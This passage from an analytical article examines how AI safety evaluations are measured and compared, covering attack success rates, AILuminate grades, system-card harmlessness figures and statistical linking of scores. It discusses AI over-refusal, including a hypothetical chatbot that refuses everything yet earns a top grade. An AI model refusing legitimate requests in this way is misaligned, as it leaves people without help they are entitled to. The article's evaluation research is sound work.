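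In a further test, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The keyword check found at least one success for 100 per cent of requests, the classifier for 80 per cent and the rubric for 50 per cent. An informal manual review found at least one for about 42 per cent. Some of the difference probably comes from false alarms, which accumulate over attempts just as real failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 50 attempts for 39.5 per cent of requests, even if the model never fails.

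The study is small, and the researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment or claim statistical significance. Nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels for these responses. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but a fall from 96.0 to 2.7 per cent is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### What few or zero failures can establish

Developers often hope to report an attack success rate of zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how high the true failure rate could still be after such a result. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, roughly 3/n. Zero failures in 520 trials therefore gives an upper bound of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174, and zero in 2,100 trials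 gives 0.14 per cent, or about one in 701.

Whether such a bound is useful depends on the harm. A rate of one in 174 might be tolerable for mild rudeness but would be alarming for usable instructions for a weapon. To have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing a problem entirely, researchers need 299 trials if the true rate is 1 per cent, 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent and 29,956 if it is 0.01 per cent.

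Kaur still gives clean results some weight. Zero failures in 520 trials multiplies the odds that the true rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent by about 14, but the odds that it is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent by only 1.3.

The Llama 2 test shows how easily a small sample can miss a real problem. When Nguyen and colleagues collected one response to each of the 50 unaltered requests, all three judges reported zero successes. With 100 responses per request, the rubric judge found at least one success for half of the requests. If every response had a 0.7 per cent chance of success, we would expect that result from 100 responses per request, but a test of 50 single responses would find no successes about 71 per cent of the time.

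The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a fifth of them, zero observed failures in 520 trials are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 per cent. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the result gives no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about AI judges of customer transactions.

Similar prompts weaken the evidence too. Benchmarks often include many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

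Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose one study finds no failures in 520 trials with model A, and another finds three in 520 with model B. If the models were equally safe, all three failures would come from B about one time in eight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, researchers need about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur estimates that the eight test suites she examined, which have between 250 and 2,100 items, would detect such a drop between 15 and 59 per cent of the time. These figures reflect the suites' sizes more than their quality, since she assumed the failure rates and two of the suites don't measure harmful responses.

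Developers rarely publish enough for readers to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If the other 324 prompts produced no harmful responses, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24 to 1.2 per cent of responses.

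## Re-running models on a common safety test

The simplest remedy for most of these problems is for one team to test every model, old and new, with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. If the team keeps this setup fixed and tests two models a year apart, any difference between their scores must come from the models, from chance, or from a judge that makes more mistakes about one model than the other. But it is hard to keep a test fixed while models improve and developers learn what it contains.

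### How AILuminate works

AILuminate is a common safety test for chatbots. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0. It covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
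- Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards, which matter only in some settings, are sexual content and unqualified advice about health, law, money or elections.

The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each category. A separate practice set of the same size comes from the same pool. Developers can request all of it, and MLCommons has published a tenth of it. In half the prompts, the user asks directly for something harmful, and in the rest the user tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The chatbot responds once to each prompt, with no follow-up.

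A group of language models then decides whether each response violates the written standard. MLCommons trained some of these judges on responses that three people had labeled, using the majority label. It keeps the judges' identities secret because a developer could otherwise use the same judges to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe. It also set the judges up to miss as few violations as possible, so they flag many responses that don't violate the standard.

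AILuminate grades a complete system, including any filters and settings, so one language model can have several grades. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists Mistral Large as Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output.

### From violation rate to grade

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the judges count as violations. MLCommons divides this by a reference score, which is the worse score of the two safest "accessible" systems it has tested. Accessible systems have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights.

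| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 or more times the reference rate |

Suppose the judges flag 300 of a system's 12,000 responses, or 2.5 per cent, and the reference rate is 2 per cent. The ratio is 1.25, so the system is rated Good. It could have no more than 12 violations to be rated Excellent.

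Sampling error matters little for the overall grade but a lot for the grades in single categories. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio in this example runs from about 1.06 to 1.48, just inside the Good range. With the same rates but only the 1,000 prompts in one category, it runs from about 0.7 to 2.2, which covers both Good and Fair. Ghosh and colleagues think the judges' mistakes cause more error than sampling does.

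By September 2025, MLCommons had posted English results for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, got Very Good, while GPT-4o and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B got Good. A small model can beat the reference easily because the reference score is the worse of two scores.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a grade of Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art. The calculation can't support that description because it guarantees that at least two accessible systems get Good or better. If every small open model gave dangerous answers, the two least dangerous would still pass. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) points out that the grades are relative and don't measure safety in absolute terms.

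### What happens to a grade when the test changes

A system can lose its grade without changing at all. The table continues the invented example.

| Change to the test | System's rate | Reference rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.25 | Good |
| Safer reference systems | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.67 | Fair |
| New prompts, twice as hard for both | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.25 | Good |
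| New prompts, harder for this system | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.67 | Fair |
| Judges that raise no false alarms | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0 | Fair |

In the last row, the original judges caught every violation but also flagged about 1.5 per cent of harmless responses. Removing these false alarms cuts the system's recorded rate by more than half, but its grade gets worse because the reference rate falls even further.

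Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right to argue that false alarms have much less effect on the grades because they raise the reference rate too. Adding about the same amount to both rates pulls the ratio toward 1, which makes systems worse than the reference look better than they are and better systems look worse. Also, if the judges flag more than 0.1 per cent of harmless responses, even a system with no violations will probably miss the Excellent grade.

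MLCommons handles these changes by tying every official score to a numbered release. Developers who publish a result must give the version, and must declare that results from withdrawn versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". They can still use an old version internally, or in a scientific paper that also reports the newest one. This stops a company from advertising an old grade, but comparing a 2024 system with a later one still requires someone to run both on the same version.

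MLCommons (2025) released version 1.1, which added French, in February 2025, but in June 2026 MLCommons still called the safety test version 1.0 on its main page. A published grade should therefore give the language and test date as well as the version number.

### Old and new models in one system card

Developers also compare models in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new releases. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives two rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model's response didn't facilitate the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model declined to engage with. Both sets of prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.

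Anthropic tested the models in two setups. One was the API, the interface that programmers use, with no added instructions. The other was the Claude.ai app, with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. (Mythos 5 isn't available in the app.)

| Model | Harmless, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless, app | Over-refusal, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
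| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |

On the API, Opus 5 facilitated harm in 3.66 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 2.54 per cent. Anthropic calls the two models "broadly comparable", but Opus 5 failed about 44 per cent more often. The published margins of error are below 0.2 points, too small for chance to explain the difference. Anthropic traces most of it to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail. Opus 5 also refused far fewer harmless requests.

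Scores depended more on the setup than on the model. Opus 5 scored 2.2 points higher in the app than on the API, while the five models on the API differed by at most 1.1 points. Comparing one company's API score with another's app score could easily produce the wrong ranking.

Under each table in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic notes that older models' results "show variance from previous system cards due to routine evaluation updates". The company has evidently re-run or rescored those models, which makes comparisons within the table much fairer than comparisons between cards. But it doesn't explain whether the prompts, the graders or both had changed, or warn readers against comparing cards. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published a year earlier, gives 98.76 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 97.27 per cent for Opus 4, which Anthropic had also re-run, using refreshed English prompts.

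The harmless response rates published for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the test between the two model cards. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, gives a rate of 99.78 per cent for Opus 4.5, while the rate for Opus 5 is 96.34 per cent. If the test had stayed the same, failures would have become about 17 times as common. But according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances and gave disordered eating its own evaluation. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's lower score to those two subjects. Some of the decline may be real, but the two published rates can't show how much.

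Anthropic still compares each new model with its predecessors. In September 2026, it ran its standard evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 and described the results as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 also compares several generations of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes the results of one test: 97.1 per cent for GPT-5.2-Thinking, 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. If the remainder are failures, the failure rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent from GPT-5.4-Thinking to GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what it is measuring, so readers can't tell what got worse.

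A company's card doesn't help much in comparing its models with a competitor's, because each company writes its own test. An outside organization can solve this problem by running every company's models on the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety startup, does this for 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, though many of the benchmarks test how autonomous agents behave rather than whether models give harmful answers in chat.

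### Harmlessness and over-refusal together

A chatbot that refuses every request has a perfect harmless response rate, but its over-refusal rate is also 100 per cent. AILuminate doesn't measure over-refusal, so this chatbot would be rated Excellent as long as the judges recognized its refusals. MLCommons concedes that such a system is possible but considers it an outlier.

Total refusal may be rare, but smaller differences in caution are common and can decide a ranking. In the app, Sonnet 5 has the best harmless response rate of Anthropic's four models, but its over-refusal rate is about three times as high as the others'. Whether it is the better choice depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose the app receives 10,000 sensitive requests and the rates in Anthropic's table apply.

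| Harmful requests | Harmful answers, Sonnet 5 | Harmful answers, Opus 5 | Wrong refusals, Sonnet 5 | Wrong refusals, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 152 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 73 | 77 | 24 |

With 100 harmful requests, Sonnet 5 prevents less than one harmful answer and adds about 106 refusals. With 5,000, it prevents 33 and adds about 54. A company worried about help with weapons might accept the first tradeoff, while one worried about rude jokes probably wouldn't accept either.

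Some tests are designed to measure both risk and over-refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. Every model gets a risk score and an over-refusal score. But Scale AI ranks the models by risk and puts over-refusal in brackets, so a model that refused everything would come first.

Harmless answers can also come from incompetence. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems seemed safe because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable version of such a system might understand more requests and give more harmful answers, even if its developers had not weakened its safeguards.

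### What a frozen test costs

Hiding a test's prompts makes it harder for developers to train on them, but testing a chatbot online sends the prompts to the servers that run it, which often belong to its developer. MLCommons asks companies not to record or share the prompts. It has also balanced the practice and official sets so that a system should score about the same on both. A much better score on the practice set would therefore suggest that the developer had trained on it. This check could miss some of that training, because both sets come from the same pool and training on one may raise the score on the other.

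MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. Other organizations keep test data secret too. Max Fenkell of Scale AI said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so his company had withheld the data for its new chemistry benchmark.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score, because a difference of a few failures could easily be chance. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic's harmful-request test was saturated at 99.78 per cent. In its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic added experimental, harder versions of both the harmful and the benign tests. It is better to keep the old test alongside a harder one than to replace it, because models that take both can help to relate scores on the two tests.

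MLCommons' leaders wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety* that benchmarks can quickly become irrelevant if they aren't updated. AILuminate's relative grades partly address this, since the standard for Good rises as the reference systems improve. These grades suit a buyer choosing among today's chatbots, but they are much less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether chatbots have become safer since 2024. That researcher would need the violation rates as well.

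Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it on new prompts. MLCommons keeps systems' responses, so it could correct a withdrawn model's old scores after improving its judges, but not after replacing its prompts. It uses small open models as references, which helps because anyone who has saved a copy can run it years later.

The most serious objection is that a common test imposes one definition of harm on everybody. Under AILuminate's rule on specialized advice, for example, sound medical advice without a disclaimer is a violation, while bad advice with a disclaimer is acceptable, because raters are instructed not to judge accuracy. A hospital choosing a chatbot would probably want the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team wrote the prompts and guidelines in line with US cultural norms and without a public comment period.

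Defenders reply that the standard is a minimum, which companies can exceed, and that separate grades for each hazard let users ignore those that don't matter to them. A publisher of adult fiction, for example, can disregard the grade for sexual content. Separate grades help when users disagree about which hazards matter, but not when they disagree about what counts as a violation. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a test it has since retired, concentrated on harms that nearly all developers recognize. That makes its results easier to accept, but it leaves out the cases where users most need to know how a model behaves.

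MLCommons' leaders call safety "subjective, contextual, and contested", but they argue that shared measurement will make AI systems safer over time. They point out that AI training became more than 50 times faster while they were running speed benchmarks. The analogy is encouraging but weak, because a faster chip is useful to almost everyone, whereas a chatbot can lower its violation rate by refusing legitimate requests. A better argument for AILuminate is that buyers need a common basis for comparison, and Peter Mattson, MLCommons' president, told AIwire that nonexperts can understand grades.

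TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reports that Mattson described the French version as a first step toward evaluating safety across "diverse languages, cultures, and value systems". So far it mainly extends the evaluation to another language, since MLCommons applies the same safety policies in every language. Other groups are writing tests from local experience. *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (tech.africa, 2026) describes a collection in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and five other languages, which its organizers published without results for any model. Running the same chatbots on these tests and on AILuminate would help show whether a good grade in English predicts safe responses for Hausa speakers.

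## Linking scores from separate studies

Researchers can't always retest every model, because companies withdraw old models and human votes cost money. They can instead try linking, which converts scores from one study to the scale of another using models, prompts or raters that both studies share. Testing organizations have linked exam scores for about a century. The calculation always produces a converted score, even when the two studies measured different things, so most of the work is checking whether that score is meaningful.

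### What educational testing requires

An exam board that writes a new test every year wants the same score to mean the same thing each time. Equating, the strongest form of linking, adjusts for one version of a test being slightly harder than another. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists its requirements. Both versions must measure the same quality, under the same instructions and scoring procedures, with equally high reliability. The conversion must also be the same whichever group of test takers it is calculated from.

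Two harmlessness studies will rarely meet all of these conditions, so usually only a weaker link is possible. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) allows for this by defining scores as comparable if people can validly relate them, even when the scores come from different times, places or procedures. But a link is valid only if both studies measure the same quality. Moses points out that one could align the scales of two sets of random numbers, even though the converted scores would predict nothing.

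In this analogy, models are the students. An anchor model, included unchanged in both studies, is like a student who sits both exams, and shared prompts are like questions that appear on both. The votes also have a counterpart in education, where scales have been built from pairwise comparisons since the 1920s. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement* (Henkel and Hills, 2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed more when they chose the better of two short answers than when they marked single answers right or wrong (an alpha of 0.80 against 0.66). Choosing was also the easier task, because one of the two answers was always correct.

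The analogy is weakest on sample size. An exam board can calculate a conversion from thousands of students, while two harmlessness studies might share three models. Moses reports one rule of thumb, which is to publish a conversion between two different tests only if their scores correlate at 0.866 or more. Even with ten anchor models, an observed correlation of 0.866 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.97, so researchers couldn't tell whether they had met the rule.

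### A worked example with anchor models

Suppose studies from two laboratories report harmlessness Elo scores, with higher scores for less harmful models. Both studies tested model A, but only study 2 tested model N, which scored 60 points above A. If A is the only anchor, meaning the only model tested in both studies, researchers can set A to zero in each and place N at +60 on study 1's scale. This assumes that a 60-point gap in study 2 would also be 60 points in study 1, which researchers can't check with only one anchor.

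Now suppose that both studies also tested model B, which scored 100 points above A in study 1 and 50 points above A in study 2. Study 2's scale seems to be compressed, perhaps because its judges voted at random more often. The usual linear link corrects for this by matching the anchors' averages and standard deviations:

converted score = mean₁ + (score − mean₂) × (SD₁ / SD₂)

The anchors average 50 in study 1 and 25 in study 2, with standard deviations of 50 and 25. N's score of 60 in study 2 therefore converts to 50 + (60 − 25) × 2, or +120, on study 1's scale, which doubles N's lead over A.

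A straight line always fits two anchors perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the line is right. A third anchor provides a test. Suppose both studies included model D, which scored 200 in study 1. If a stretch factor of two is correct, D should have scored 100 in study 2.

| Anchor | Study 1 | Study 2, expected | Study 2, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 200 | 100 | −20 |

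D actually scored −20, which rules out a linear link. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 120-point gap between D's expected and observed scores. The standard error of that gap is about 42 points if B's and D's leads over A each rest on 400 independent votes in each study. A curved conversion wouldn't help either, because D is the least harmful of the three anchors in study 1 and the most harmful in study 2.

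A smaller miss would be harder to interpret. If D had scored 70, the anchors would be in the same order in both studies, and a curve could pass through all three points. Random votes would produce such a curve, since they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 30 per cent of votes random, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to 69, but a lead of 400 shrinks to 226, not the 276 that the same proportion would give. Researchers would need a fourth anchor to test the curve, just as they needed a third to test the line.

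### When a new instruction changes the quality

Suppose the judges in study 2 had instructions to penalize evasive responses, as Anthropic's judges did in December 2022, and the judges in study 1 didn't. Suppose also that A is a helpful-only model, B explains its refusals, and D refuses evasively. D's score in study 2 would then be low because every gap between scores was half as large as in study 1 and D also lost 120 points for being evasive.

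The same thing could have happened to N, and its score of 60 doesn't show how much it lost.

| Points N lost for evasiveness | N's score in study 2 | N's score on study 1's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 40 | 60 | 200 |
| 90 | 60 | 300 |

No linear conversion can work here, because it would turn each study 2 score into exactly one study 1 score, and a study 2 score of 60 could correspond to 120, 200 or 300. If ten anchor models that explain their refusals all fell on one line and ten evasive anchor models all fell below it, researchers would have good evidence that the studies had measured different qualities. They still couldn't convert N's score without knowing how evasive N was.

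Exam boards have had the same problem. One table converted scores between the two main US college admissions tests, the ACT, where mathematics made up 25 per cent of the score, and the SAT, where it made up 50 per cent. According to Moses, the right conversion differed for men and women and between ethnic groups, largely because of this difference in weight. A link between the two harmlessness studies would need one conversion for evasive models and another for the rest, but most models are evasive only some of the time.

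### How errors add up

Even if both studies measure the same quality, a linked score is less precise than a direct one. Suppose study 1 finds model A 80 points above an anchor, and study 2 finds model C 30 points above the same anchor. If the scales have the same spread, A leads C by 50 points. Each study's result has a standard error of 17 points, and independent errors add as squares:

√(17² + 17²) = 24

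The 95 per cent interval for A's lead therefore runs from about 3 to 97 points. A direct comparison with 400 votes would have a standard error of 17 points. To get the same precision through the anchor, the two studies would need 800 votes each, four times as many in total as the direct comparison. Each further link adds error, so the estimated difference between two models connected by four 400-vote comparisons would have a standard error of 34 points.

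Multiplying a study's scores by a factor multiplies their standard error by the same factor. If the researchers had to double study 2's scores, its standard error would rise to 34 points and the combined standard error to 38, even if they knew the factor of two exactly.

They rarely know that. In the worked example, the stretch comes from gaps of 100 and 50 points between A and B. If each gap has a standard error of 17 points, the 95 per cent interval for the stretch runs from about 1 to about 6. N could then belong almost anywhere between +60 and +360 on study 1's scale. Anchors with gaps of 300 and 150 points would narrow the interval for the stretch to about 1.5 to 2.8, so researchers should choose anchors that are far apart in harmlessness.

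Using several anchors also helps to expose a bad one. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's administrators linked each new test to four old ones, partly for this reason. Suppose study 2's scores need an increase of 15, 20, 25 or 90 points, depending on which of four anchor models is used. The average is 37.5, but it would be 20 without the last model. Dropping that model would make the link look better, but could be a serious mistake if it is the only evasive one of the four.

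Raters' standards can also change between studies. For essay questions, Moses recommends trend scoring, in which the new raters mark some of the old essays again. The difference between the two sets of marks shows how much stricter or more lenient the new raters are. Harmlessness researchers can do the same without access to the anchor models if they have kept those models' responses.

### A joint model of both studies

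Instead of converting published scores, researchers could pool the individual votes from both studies and fit one statistical model to all of them. This makes it possible to estimate the effects of prompts, raters and instructions separately. One such model extends the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds that rater r finds model i's response to prompt p less harmful than model j's are

a_r × [(s_i − s_j) + (u_ip − u_jp) + b_k × (x_ip − x_jp)]

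- s_i is model i's overall rating.
- u_ip is a model-by-prompt effect. It is positive if model i does better on prompt p than its overall rating would predict.
- x_ip is a feature of the response, such as its length, or 1 if it is evasive and 0 if it isn't.
- b_k is the weight that judges in study k give to that feature.
- a_r is rater r's sensitivity to the difference between the responses. A typical rater has a value of 1, and a rater who votes at random has a value of 0.

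A rater's general strictness doesn't appear in the formula because it applies equally to both responses and cancels out. A prompt's general difficulty for models cancels out for the same reason.

Suppose model i's rating is 0.4 above model j's, and i does a further 0.3 better than j on one prompt. Model i's response is evasive and j's isn't. If study 1's judges ignore evasiveness, so that b is 0, the log-odds are 0.7 and a typical rater prefers i's response 67 per cent of the time. If b is −0.8 in study 2, the log-odds are −0.1 and a typical rater prefers i's response 48 per cent of the time. The joint model can represent this reversal without changing either language model's rating.

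The votes can determine all these values only if at least one anchor model connects the studies. Without one, the ratings from each study could shift up or down independently. Researchers also have to fix the average sensitivity, because doubling every rater's sensitivity and halving everything inside the square brackets would leave all the predictions unchanged. If they fix it separately in each study, they assume that the two panels are equally sensitive on average. They could estimate any difference between the panels if some raters took part in both studies or if the anchor models' ratings were far apart.

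To estimate a model-by-prompt effect, researchers need several votes on each model's responses to the same prompt. With only one vote, they can't distinguish the effect from chance. They also need some of the same prompts in both studies. Otherwise, if a model does worse in the second study, they can't tell whether the prompts suited it badly or the judges disliked its responses.

The weight on evasiveness can be estimated only if models vary in how evasive they are from one response to the next. If D is always evasive and the other models never are, a low rating for D and a heavy penalty for evasiveness predict the same votes within a study. The method also requires labeling evasive responses by the same standard in both studies, and labeling errors will carry over into the ratings.

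Parts of this model already exist. Arena's style control estimates the effects of length and formatting. *am-ELO* (2025) adds a term for each annotator's ability to distinguish between models, and uses negative terms to identify annotators who tend to prefer the weaker model. In a harmlessness study, a negative term could come from a careless annotator or from one with different values.

Researchers who use the joint model still have to choose a target. The ratings s_i compare models at equal levels of evasiveness, so researchers have to add the penalty back to predict scores under study 2's instruction, but not to predict study 1's scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines its target as the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed set of prompts with equal weight on every pair of models, because when votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry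 formula, the scores also depend on the mix of prompts and the weights.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Educational researchers have long used a similar model for marks on a fixed scale. In 1960, Georg Rasch proposed that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. A many-facet Rasch model adds other influences, or facets, such as the rater. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies one to hate speech, using 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide.

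Their model predicts the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over the next milder one, such as "strongly agree" over "agree":

θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is how hateful comment n is, and δ_i is how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to say yes to question i. α_j is the severity of rater j, and a rater with a higher value is less likely to call something hateful. τ_k is the extra threshold for answer k. If θ is 2, δ and α are both 0.5 and τ is 0, the log-odds are 1, so the rater is 2.7 times as likely to choose the more hateful answer as the less hateful one. If α is 1.5 instead, the two answers are equally likely.

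The model can distinguish a rater's leniency from a comment's mildness only if raters have some comments in common. In the original human ratings, much of this overlap came from 70 reference comments, each rated more than 200 times. A harmlessness study could use the same design by having every rater judge a common set of model responses.

Sachdeva and Boudol also tried linking two scales. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate 5,990 of the comments, and built a scale from those ratings alone. They then aligned it with the human scale using a single anchor, the question about the comment's sentiment. The questions about disrespect and insults had similar spacing on both scales. Those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale, because the models answered yes only to more extreme comments than the human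 raters did.

The two scales still rank the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916), so a high correlation doesn't show that a linear link will work for the worst material. Two harmlessness studies whose anchors gave only mildly harmful responses could pass the three-anchor test and still differ in how they score instructions for a weapon.

A single severity value could not fully describe a language model. All nine models saw hatefulness more readily than the median person, but 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly from what the models' general severity would predict. The models were especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech", and all nine judged comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their general severity implied. Correcting for each rater's average severity would not remove these differences.

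Changing the order of the questions also changed some models' answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol put genocide first and sentiment last, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by nearly half. The effect was significant for only four of the nine models, but a study that publishes its questions without their order omits a detail that can change its scores.

Human and AI raters don't automatically share a scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate many-facet Rasch models to people's and language models' ratings of summaries. Each fit has its own zero point, so a person and a language model with the same severity value aren't necessarily equally strict.

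Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the questions, the raters or the definition of the quality, rather than adding terms until the model fits. This approach suits linking harmlessness scores, because a failed anchor is often more informative than the converted score would have been.

### Joining capability benchmarks through shared models

The most ambitious example of linking AI scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), measures capabilities rather than harmlessness. It combines results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale. Most models had been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, so the paper used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

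They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability, which allows for different spreads across benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if results from other models link their benchmarks. To strengthen these links, Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

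The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as in the anchor example. Adding a constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

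Ho and colleagues' capability score for each model predicted benchmark results fairly well, though they acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which describes models good at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics.

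Harmlessness may also have a common dimension, since safety training often covers many kinds of harm at once, and a model that refuses to help with burglary will probably refuse to help with fraud. But this assumption seems much weaker for harmlessness than for capabilities. More capable models tend to do better on most capability benchmarks, while a more cautious model does better on tests of harmful requests and worse on tests of over-refusal.

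In a hypothetical example, a very cautious model gives harmless responses to 95 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 20 per cent of harmless ones. If the two tests have the same difficulty and slope, the single number that best fits both scores predicts 57.5 per cent on each test, which is 37.5 points too low on the first and 37.5 points too high on the second. A less cautious model with the two scores reversed would get the same number.

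Even if over-refusal were left out, a single score couldn't describe a model that had become more harmful on some prompts and less harmful on others. Ford and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o on prompts with images but less harmful on text-only versions of the same attacks.

High scores are also difficult to link. A model with a harmless response rate of 99 per cent fails five times as often as one with 99.8 per cent, but Ho and colleagues' method would treat this as a difference of less than one percentage point because it minimizes squared errors in the scores. A version for harmlessness would need to fit the counts of failures instead, and to include harder tests on which the models still differ.

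Scores that combine several dimensions can still be linked. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) explains that the total scores on two exams have to measure the same thing, but that this can be a complicated mixture of skills. Two harmlessness studies could therefore combine violence, privacy and evasiveness and still be linkable, provided that each had the same weight in both studies. Published studies seldom state these weights, and nobody sets them when crowdworkers use their own intuitions.

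### What a study has to publish

A table of Elo scores is too little for a good link. Other researchers need the following:

- The exact instructions to judges, with the questions in their original order
- The prompts, and which prompt each response answers
- Every vote, including ties, with an anonymous label for each rater, the date and the order in which the rater saw the responses
- The exact version of any AI judge or preference model, its settings and its full prompt
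- The sampling settings and system prompt for each tested model
- The rule for ties and for votes that both responses are bad
- The full responses of several anchor models, kept so that new judges can compare them with new models

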